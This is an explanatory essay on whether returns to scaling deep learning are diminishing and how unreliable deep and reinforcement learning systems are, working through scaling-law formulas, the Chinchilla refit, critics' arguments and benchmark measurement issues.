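# Are returns to scaling deep learning diminishing, and how unreliable are deep and reinforcement learning?

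## What do the two claims say?

Deep learning is the method behind most current AI systems, including image recognisers, game-playing programs and chatbots. Engineers build a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. They tune the settings on examples until the outputs are good, instead of writing out the rules for the system to follow. Since the early 2010s, developers have made these networks larger and trained them on more data with more computing power, a practice called scaling.

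Critics of deep learning claim that further scaling yields smaller and smaller improvements, and that the resulting systems are unreliable in ways that scaling does not fix. Many critics combine the two claims to conclude that AI needs a different design. Both claims are older than today's chatbots, and each contains several assertions, some of which could be true even if others are false.

### How a network learns

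A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, with connections from each layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training sets the weights and a few other adjustable numbers, which together are the network's parameters. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), explains this with the example of recognizing handwritten digits. The input units represent an image's pixels, the output units represent the possible digits, and each training image is labeled with the correct digit. After the network produces an answer, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network identifies the digit correctly in most images, including new ones.

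Language models learn in much the same way, but nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the answers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln *p*. That is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for one half, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy, is the average of these errors over unseen text. It cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", for example, both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss.

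This first stage of training is called pretraining. It takes an enormous amount of compute, or arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Because of this cost, developers want to know in advance how much a larger run will improve a system. They predict this with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past runs that relate loss or performance to parameters, data and compute.

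A pretrained model only continues text. To make it follow instructions or solve problems, developers train it further, and much of this later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples. The system, called the agent, takes actions and receives a reward, which is a number. In a video game, an action might be a joystick movement and the reward might be the points scored. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In deep RL, a neural network computes the policy, so training again means adjusting parameters, this time to make the actions that led to reward more probable. When the agent is a language model, each token it writes can be treated as an action. The reward often comes at the end of the response, from a person's rating or from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem.

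A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but each answer still takes computation, called inference compute. Reasoning systems use a lot of it because they write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and misread the clues to fit. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and settled on coffee.

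A developer can now add compute during pretraining, during reinforcement learning, or when the model is answering. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from the last two. A claim about "returns to scaling" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which of these three uses of compute is growing.

### Where the dispute comes from

Marcus's 2018 paper opens with a December 2017 remark by François Chollet, then at Google, that "we've entered diminishing returns territory" for most problems where deep learning had brought transformative gains, such as vision and speech. The paper is mostly about ten other concerns, including deep learning's need for large amounts of data, the poor transfer of skills to slightly altered tasks, the difulty of telling causes from correlations, and answers that nobody can fully trust. He traced many of these to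 one cause: networks interpolate well between their training examples but do badly outside the region those examples cover.

His clearest illustration is a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, with one unit per digit. The training set held only even numbers. The networks copied even numbers, including some absent from training, but failed on all the odd ones; given 15, a network returned 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so training never required the last output unit to switch on. Adding units or layers did not help. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but supplement it with symbol manipulation, the older style of AI in which explicit rules operate on variables, as in algebra. A system that combines the two is called hybrid or neurosymbolic.

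Four years later, Marcus focused on diminishing returns in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), writing that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He objected that scaling smoothly reduces error in predicting words, which in his view is not comprehension. He also argued that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, and compared them to Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably began to slow. Marcus later told *Communications of the ACM* that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI with human-like flexibility. That claim still allows for a good deal of progress short of AGI.

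The best-known statement on the other side is Rich Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton observed that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This hand-built knowledge helped at first but brought diminishing returns, and the programs eventually lost to general methods that could use more computation. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people play. The same thing happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton wrote that two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to scale without limit, and gave the steadily falling cost of computation as the underlying reason general methods win.

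The scaling hypothesis is bolder than Sutton's lesson, which is about method in general. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor. On this view, intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience at sufficient scale, and many faults of small networks disappear as the networks grow. Gwern argued that a small network trained on little data memorises fragments and picks up superficial cues, because these are quickest to learn. With enough varied data, training comes to favour the real procedure because it takes less capacity than memorisation, as when learning to add takes less than memorising every sum.

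In the copying experiment, Marcus added units while the training data stayed narrow. Gwern's mechanism needs the data to broaden as well, so that it covers more of the world and shortcuts stop working. Both could be right about their own case, but they disagree about whether any feasible training set is broad enough for the situations people care about.

### The argument as four premises

The critics' case, put together from its various versions, runs as follows:

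1. Each further unit of data or compute buys less improvement than the one before.
2. Data and compute cannot keep growing fast enough to compensate.
3. The failures that remain are of a kind that scale does not remove.
4. So progress needs another architecture, that is, a different design for the network or for the system around it.

Few critics rely equally on all four. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) focused on rising costs and said little about incurable failures. Part of their case is a rough calculation. Statistical error falls, at best, with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times the data. If the network has to grow in step with the data, it also needs four times the parameters. Training compute rises with the product of the two, so it increases sixteenfold. They inferred that progress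 on the existing course would become unaffordable and that the field would need far more efficient methods, which might come from changes within deep learning or from outside it. Marcus (2018), by contrast, emphasized failures outside the training data and hardly discussed the price of compute.

Each premise can be true or false separately. Shrinking returns do not necessarily slow progress. If each step takes ten times the compute of the last, and the supply of compute grows tenfold on a regular schedule, the steps arrive at a steady pace. A slowdown follows only if the inputs also fall behind. Sutton's essay is a direct reply to that premise, since its central point is the falling cost of compute, but it contains no argument against shrinking returns. Gains in algorithmic efficiency also help the inputs keep up, because a training method that needs less compute to reach the same performance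 lets researchers do more with the same chips.

Whether scaling can fix every kind of failure is another question. Loss might keep falling at low cost while one class of mistakes remains, or scaling might in principle fix every mistake but cost more than anyone will spend.

The conclusion about architecture depends on the often unstated assumption that the alternative would escape the same limits. A shortage of data, for instance, could hurt a new design as much as the old one. The conclusion could also be true even if all the other premises were false, because a new architecture might be cheaper. "Another architecture" can mean anything from Marcus's symbolic additions to outright replacement.

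### Four meanings of "diminishing returns"

The economist Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib in November 2024, illustrated diminishing returns with economics books. Someone who has fully absorbed ten well-chosen ones knows quite a bit of economics. Reading a hundred more will not teach them ten times as much, and Sumner doubted that it would teach them even twice as much. Gwern replied in the comments that this should surprise nobody in the field, because returns to data had diminished from the start, and researchers had measured by how much and designed their models accordingly. The open questions were how fast returns diminished and why.

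How fast returns diminish depends on what is being measured. In the most exact sense, diminishing returns means that each additional unit of data or compute reduces loss by less than the unit before. Graphs can hide or exaggerate this. If every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, the results form a straight line on a chart whose horizontal axis goes up in powers of ten, but on an ordinary axis they rise steeply and then flatten.

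A second meaning concerns ability, such as passing examinations, fixing software or carrying out research. People mostly care about this one, and it need not change in proportion to loss. A third is economic value per dollar. Gwern separated the three in an Econlib comment about rumours of disappointing new models. A model might predict text less well than the scaling laws forecast. It might predict text as well as forecast but not improve on tests of ability. Or it might do better on the tests but leave users unimpressed. These problems would have different causes, and some would threaten further progress much more than others.

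A capable system can also be of little use simply because it is too expensive to run. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, from late 2024, gives the example of a system that outperforms human experts but costs a billion dollars to run on a day's worth of tasks. Conversely, a modest gain in accuracy can make a system much more valuable if it lets a customer stop checking every answer.

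"Wall" and "plateau" suggest a complete halt, which is a much stronger claim than the other three. A curve with diminishing returns can keep improving indefinitely, but more slowly. Marcus's 2022 essay has "wall" in its title but "diminishing returns" in its text. A halt may also affect only one way of scaling. Obsolete distinguished a plateau in pretraining from a halt in deep learning as a whole, since longer reasoning at answer time offered another way to use compute.

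### Four meanings of "unreliable"

In ordinary speech, an unreliable machine is one that fails often. Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors require more than a low failure rate, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies their approach to AI. The paper treats reliability as separate from average accuracy, so a limited system can be dependable within its limits while a more capable one is unreliable.

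Some unreliability arises in training, before anyone uses the system. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, and a number called the random seed determines them. Two runs of the same code with different seeds can produce a good policy and a poor one. RL is especially prone to this because the agent's actions produce much of the data it learns from, so a chance event early in training can affect everything after it. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure this variation by the spread between the middle runs and by the average result of the worst runs. They also track sudden drops in performance within a single run. These problems fall on the developer, who can train several times and keep the best result.

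Users see a different kind of variation, in which the same finished model succeeds at a task on Monday and fails at it on Tuesday. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so repeated tries differ. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of tries that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64.

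Marcus has mostly had in mind failure under changed conditions. The cause is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. His example in Nautilus was a Tesla in self-driving mode that came upon a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road and recognised neither the person nor the sign. Rabanser and colleagues test far more ordinary changes. They reword a request, reorder the fields in a database or make a tool time out, then divide the accuracy after the change by the accuracy before it. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition of "reliability", which covers only the conditions a system was designed for, and use "robustness" for safe behaviour across a wider range of conditions.

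The last meaning is that nobody can tell beforehand which answers will be wrong. Imagine two systems that each read 95% of a company's forms correctly. One fails only on handwritten forms, so the company gives those to a clerk. The other makes mistakes at random and is equally confident in every answer, so somebody has to check every form. It would help if the system were well calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence were right. Rabanser and colleagues also assess how much damage a failure does, since a badly formatted reply and a deleted database each count as one error in an average. They keep that measure out of their overall score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

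## How does prediction error fall as data and compute grow?

Of the things people call "diminishing returns", only the fall in loss has a formula. Researchers have trained hundreds of language models of different sizes and found that a simple curve, the power law, closely fits their losses. Lilian Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) ranks this among the most important empirical findings in deep learning. Every such curve has diminishing returns, so the critics' first premise is true of loss, and was true years before anyone claimed that scaling had hit a wall. Researchers still disagree about how steeply the curve falls towards its floor and how far past the measured points it can be trusted.

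### What a power law implies

Call the reducible loss R. It is the loss minus the irreducible part, so it measures how far a model still is from the best possible predictor. Under a power law,

R = k/Cˢ

where C is compute, k is a constant and s is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls. If a developer multiplies compute by m, the reducible loss becomes k/(mC)ˢ, which is the old value divided by mˢ. That factor does not depend on C. A tenfold increase therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss whether the starting point is a laptop experiment or the largest training run in the world.

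Equal additions of compute, by contrast, reduce the loss by less each time. Suppose s is 0.15 and one unit of compute leaves a reducible loss of 1. Ten units lower the loss to 0.71, a hundred to 0.50 and a thousand to 0.35. The first nine added units remove 0.29, but the next nine, which bring the total to 19, remove less than 0.07. In general, when the compute is C and the reducible loss is R, an extra unit removes about sR/C. This amount shrinks with every addition because R falls and C rises.

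Under a power law, returns diminish from the first unit of data or compute, so there is no "point of diminishing returns", as Marcus called it in 2022. On a chart where both axes go up in powers of ten, the reducible loss forms a straight line, but the total loss flattens as it nears the irreducible loss. Flattening total loss therefore isn't, by itself, a sign that scaling has stopped working.

### From Hestness to Chinchilla

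Papers from 2001 reported power laws linking performance to dataset size. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, found them in deep learning, on tasks that included translation and speech recognition. According to the *scaling laws literature review* by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, a network trained on very little data usually does no better than guessing. With more data, its error falls as a power law and eventually flattens out.

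Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, applied the method to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They trained networks ranging from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in each resource when the others were not limiting it. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. The paper states that returns diminish with scale because the trends are power laws.

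Returns diminish faster still when only one resource grows. In *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny, stripped-down model with a fixed size of 2.4 million parameters on increasing amounts of news text. With about 30% of the text, the model reached roughly 90% of the accuracy it achieved with the full set. A model this small soon reaches the limit of what it can learn, so the result is weak evidence of how much more data would help a developer who can also enlarge the model.

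That raises the question of how to divide a budget. Training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the network computes its prediction. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. At a fixed budget, a model twice as large can read only half as much text.

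Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most additional compute should go toward making models larger. Their scaling laws imply that ten times the compute should be used to train a model with about 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

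Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between parameters and training tokens. The most direct was to fix a compute budget, train models of many sizes within it and see which had the lowest loss. All three methods suggested that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

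So scaling seemed to require so much compute partly because the compute budget had been divided poorly. A scaling law describes how much compute improved results under a particular training method, and someone may find a better method.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues first to the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments that gradient descent makes. Developers usually lower it during a run, and most of the benefit comes near the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end there. This made short runs look worse than they were, which favoured small models trained for longer at small budgets. As a result, the best model size seemed to grow too steeply with budget. The 2020 models were also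 smaller, many with under 100 million parameters, and the relation between budget and best size turned out to curve slightly.

The way parameters were counted in 2020 pushed the result in the same direction. The counts left out the embedding parameters, which form the table that turns tokens into numbers. This table is a small part of a large model but makes up most of the smallest networks. For example, a two-layer network with a width of 128 has about 0.4 million counted parameters and 6.4 million uncounted ones. As networks grow, the uncounted share shrinks, so the counted size grows by a larger factor than the true size.

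### The Chinchilla formula, worked through

The third of Hoffmann's methods was to fit a formula to all the results at once:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss and E is its irreducible part. A/Nᵅ is the penalty for limited size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/Dᵝ is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

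Those constants give the following results for a model of Chinchilla's size, for one with ten times the parameters and tokens, and for one with a hundred times as many of both. Each step multiplies compute by a hundred.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
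| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.12. The second lowers it by only about 0.06, though it adds a hundred times as much compute as the first. But each increase removes the same proportion of the remaining reducible loss, about half.

The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from Epoch AI, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, and found that the formula with its printed constants fitted them badly. Rounding was partly to blame. The data exponent was rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest of the error came from the fitting software, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up.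 This made the numbers smaller, so the software stopped before it had found the best fit. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake.

The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With the unrounded constants, the losses in the example become 1.97, 1.89 and 1.85, and the second hundredfold rise reduces loss by about 44% as much as the first. Returns still diminish, but the floor, E, is higher. It is now slightly above the 1.81 that the printed constants give for a model with 700 billion parameters, so under the refit that loss is unreachable at any scale. The standard error on the new floor is 0.03, so the true floor could be somewhat lower.

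The correction strengthened the case for growing parameters and data equally. The printed formula had implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, although its builders had used 20. The refit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods. But the correction did not support the claimed precision. Hoffmann and colleagues had put the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the refit with a different way of reading the figure and again found an interval more than forty times as wide as the original, centred on an exponent of about 0.50.

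### Does halving the loss take a thousand times the resources?

Some physicists think the exponents alone settle whether returns are diminishing. Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi published *The wall confronting large language models* in 2025, and Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) restate its argument and answer its critics in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. They accept that there is no wall in the strict sense, which they define as error rising as resources grow, but they object to the amount of resources needed to reduce error. Language models have exponents of roughly 0.05 to 0.10. If the loss is A/Nᵅ, where N now stands for any resource, halving the loss takes 2 to the power 1/α times as much of that resource. For an exponent of 0.1, that is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 times as much.

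They compare deep learning with numerical simulation. A typical grid method for solving equations has an exponent of 2, so halving its error takes only about 1.4 times the resources. Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, have an exponent of one half and need four times the resources, which is already considered poor in the field. The factor of 1,024 for deep learning is far worse, and they call the whole approach unsustainable.

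The arithmetic is right, but total loss is the wrong target, because a language model's loss cannot go to zero, while a simulation's error in principle can. For example, the best possible forecast of a fair coin gives each side a probability of one half and has a loss of 0.693. A forecaster who believes in a 60% chance of heads has a loss of 0.714. Correcting that belief removes all of the removable error but lowers the total loss by only 3%, so no forecaster could halve it.

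Text has the same problem on a larger scale. In the worked example, half of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 would be 0.97, far below either estimate of the floor. If those estimates are even roughly right, no amount of resources would halve the loss, and neither would any other architecture predicting the same tokens. Halving the loss is therefore of little use as a target for engineers. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that the trends must level off because language is partly unpredictable, although their own formulas had no floor. They suggested that distance from the floor would be a more meaningful measure.

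Halving the reducible loss takes far less compute than halving the total loss. When a developer splits the budget well, both penalties in the Chinchilla formula fall as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β). This exponent is about 0.15 with the printed constants and 0.18 with the refitted ones, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 or 50 times the compute, respectively. Halving the total loss would take about a million times the compute under Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.05.

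Succi and colleagues reply by calculating a running exponent, the percentage fall in total loss for each 1% rise in resources, N. The total includes an irreducible part, which they call a "pedestal". Even if the underlying exponent is one third, a pedestal of just 1% of the starting loss makes up most of the total loss once N passes about a million. Large models are far past that point, so on this view the small exponents describe them.

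But the running exponent is the underlying exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, so it approaches zero as a model approaches the best possible predictor, however efficiently the model gets there. With the printed constants, about 13% of Chinchilla's loss is reducible, and the running exponent for compute is only about 0.02. A hundred times the compute would halve the reducible loss and nearly halve the running exponent, making a much better model look like a worse use of compute.

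A weaker version of the complaint holds, because halving the reducible loss three times would take between a hundred thousand and a million times the compute. Whether that is unsustainable depends on how much ability each halving adds and how cheap compute becomes. Scaling laws count operations, not the energy or money each one requires. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) therefore calls this quantity "logical compute", and argues that it helps explain how progress has stayed economically meaningful despite diminishing returns. The physicists' case for "energy burnout" needs figures for energy per operation, which a scaling exponent does not provide.

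### Why is the curve a power law?

Theories differ on whether the shape of the error curve comes from the data or from the network. This matters to critics who want a new architecture, because a limit set by the text would also apply to other architectures trained on it.

In a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, the rate at which error falls depends on d, the number of independent directions in which the data vary. The network approximates the right answer by dividing this d-dimensional region into N small cells. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many cells. If the network fits a sloping plane within each cell, the squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the width. The error therefore falls as N^(−4/d), which is slower when d is larger. Succi and colleagues adopt this account and take d to be around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of −0.04.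 They add that error would fall even more slowly with rough, irregular data, and they recommend "world models" informed by physics.

The theory may not suit their purpose. The error in the derivation goes to zero as the number of cells grows, so it corresponds to the reducible loss. Its exponent is therefore most naturally compared with the Chinchilla exponents of about one third, which would put d near 12. If d really is a property of the data, it would also affect a world model trained on the same data.

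Another explanation is that wider models have less interference between the things they represent. A language model must represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more abstract meanings, as directions in a space of only a few thousand dimensions (the model's width). These directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, and the overlaps cause interference. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* covers work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, who showed in a simplified model that this interference falls in proportion to 1/width. They then examined the output layers of four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that the overlaps shrank as predicted. Loss fell with width at an exponent of 0.91 in these models and 0.88 in the Chinchilla data, compared with a predicted exponent of 1.

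These figures are far larger than one third because they measure how error falls with a network's width, not with its number of parameters, N. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows with the cube of the width, so an error proportional to 1/width falls as N to the power −1/3. That is close to the size exponent in both versions of the Chinchilla formula. The theory also makes a prediction that could be proved wrong, which is that this source of error should vanish once the network is as wide as its vocabulary, because every token then has its own direction. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes only part of the loss to width, and other parts to depth and training time.

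The same MIT work considers an older idea, in which a network stores common concepts cleanly and drops the rest. A larger network then picks up rarer concepts, which matter less often. This produces a power law only if the concepts' frequencies also follow one, and the open models did not behave this way. According to the blog post *scaling laws*, Cagnetta and colleagues in 2026 predicted the data exponent from two measurable statistics of a body of text, before training a model on it.

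Loss does not have to follow a power law. Epoch AI cites a 2022 result by Sorscher and colleagues in which loss fell exponentially with dataset size on at least some tasks, which is much faster than any power law.

### How far can anyone extend the curve?

A developer fits the formula to a series of small models and uses it to predict the loss of a large one. Chinchilla is an encouraging example. It used nearly 200 times the largest compute budget in the fixed-budget method (3 × 10²¹ FLOP), and the advice to train a smaller model for longer still proved sound. But that advice could be right even if the extrapolation was fairly inaccurate. Predicting an exact loss, or the compute needed to reach it, is much harder.

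Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how uncertain it is to extrapolate scaling curves beyond the training runs used to fit them. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to four sets of published training results by the standard procedure, then searched for other constants that matched the results at least as well. At 300 times the largest training run, these equally good curves disagreed about the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of the disagreement came from poor fitting, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. Better software would not remove all of it, since two curves within 1% of the best fit in an artificial example still differed by a factor of about 75.

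The two sets of Chinchilla constants show how this can happen. Over the range where there are data, a loss curve that falls slowly toward a low floor looks much like one that falls quickly toward a higher floor, and the two separate only beyond that range. Kaplan's formulas, which fitted the models of 2020 well, are an extreme case of the slow curve, with very small exponents and no floor. The argument from small exponents therefore depends on the part of the curve that the data constrain least, but so does any confident claim about how much reducible loss is left.

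Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed scaling studies and found that they differed in the equation, the training setup and the fitting method, any of which can change the conclusion. Studies disagree, for example, on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Even with a fixed equation, Besiroglu and colleagues could only place that ratio between 4 and 40 for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Weng devotes a section to the difficulty of fitting and includes a toy simulation.

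All these ranges assume that the large models will follow the same formula as the small ones, but they may not. Epoch AI also cites a 2022 finding by Caballero and colleagues that breaks in a scaling trend are hard to predict from smaller-scale data.

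## Does a small fall in error mean a small gain in ability?

Loss and ability can move at different rates because loss averages over every token, including thousands of easy ones, while an ability may depend on very few. Suppose ten tokens in every thousand are the results of calculations, and a model raises the probability it gives to the right result from 10% to 90%. It has gone from usually wrong at arithmetic to usually right, yet its average loss has fallen by only about 0.02. A model could also lower its loss by the same amount by predicting common words slightly better, with no noticeable gain in ability.

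Ability can therefore improve a lot or not at all as improvements in loss shrink. Measures of ability are also distorted, and some distortions make returns appear to diminish while others hide diminishing returns.

### Tests with a ceiling

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, to argue that progress is slowing. Shukla plotted models' scores against their estimated training compute and drew an S-shaped curve through two of the models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. The curve reaches 90%, Shukla's stand-in for AGI, at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95%. Shukla concludes that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points. But the essay also gives the slope as 12 points per tenfold increase at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond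 10²⁷, so the figure of 1 to 2 points applies only to part of the range.

The flattening comes from the S-shaped curve, which Shukla chose in advance. Scores from two models are not enough to show it. The curve also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla formula 0.34 is the exponent for parameters, and the exponent for compute is about half as large.

A score capped at 100% must eventually flatten, even if the model keeps improving. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by 2.7. Starting from even odds, its scores would be 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3, although the odds improve by the same factor each time. Going from 90% to 95% also halves the errors, although Shukla objects that it takes more than five times the compute "for just five additional percentage points".

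The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%, so scores can level off while models keep improving. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on the original MMLU. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Meanwhile, the best score on a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% in spring 2026, an improvement that MMLU scores alone would not have revealed.

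Once a test is saturated, its scores can't show whether ability is still growing. A fast-rising score can also overstate ability. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models had passed human performance on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

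For a few years, researchers argued about whether models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones scored far better. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If scaling worked this way, a modest fall in loss could bring a large and unexpected gain in ability.

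Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of the jumps. Much of the arithmetic testing gave credit only when the whole answer was right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting a five-token answer right is about p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so a steady gain in skill makes the score rise slowly at first and then steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same models' outputs, giving partial credit according to how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, both of which withhold partial credit. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by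 choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that loss on some of these tasks improved while accuracy stayed flat. The jumps in accuracy still matter despite the reply, because a user who needs the right total can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct.

Later work did not fully support either side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes at the same pretraining loss and found that they performed about equally well. On some tasks, including MMLU and school mathematics, performance stayed at chance until loss fell below a threshold. Using smoother scores did not remove the threshold. A second paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, from 2024, found another reason why multiple-choice results are hard to forecast. The score depends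 on the probabilities the model gives to both the right option and each of the wrong ones, and the probabilities of the wrong options can rise or fall with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) reviewed published results and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases, so any particular ability remains much harder to forecast than loss.

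### How errors add up over long tasks

The arithmetic that makes a five-token answer harder than a single token has a much larger effect on work with hundreds of steps. Suppose a model completes each step correctly with probability p, errors are independent, and one error ruins the task. It then completes H steps with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length it completes half the time:

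H = ln 0.5 / ln p

H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 steps at 99.9%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score by only 0.9 percentage points, near the maximum.

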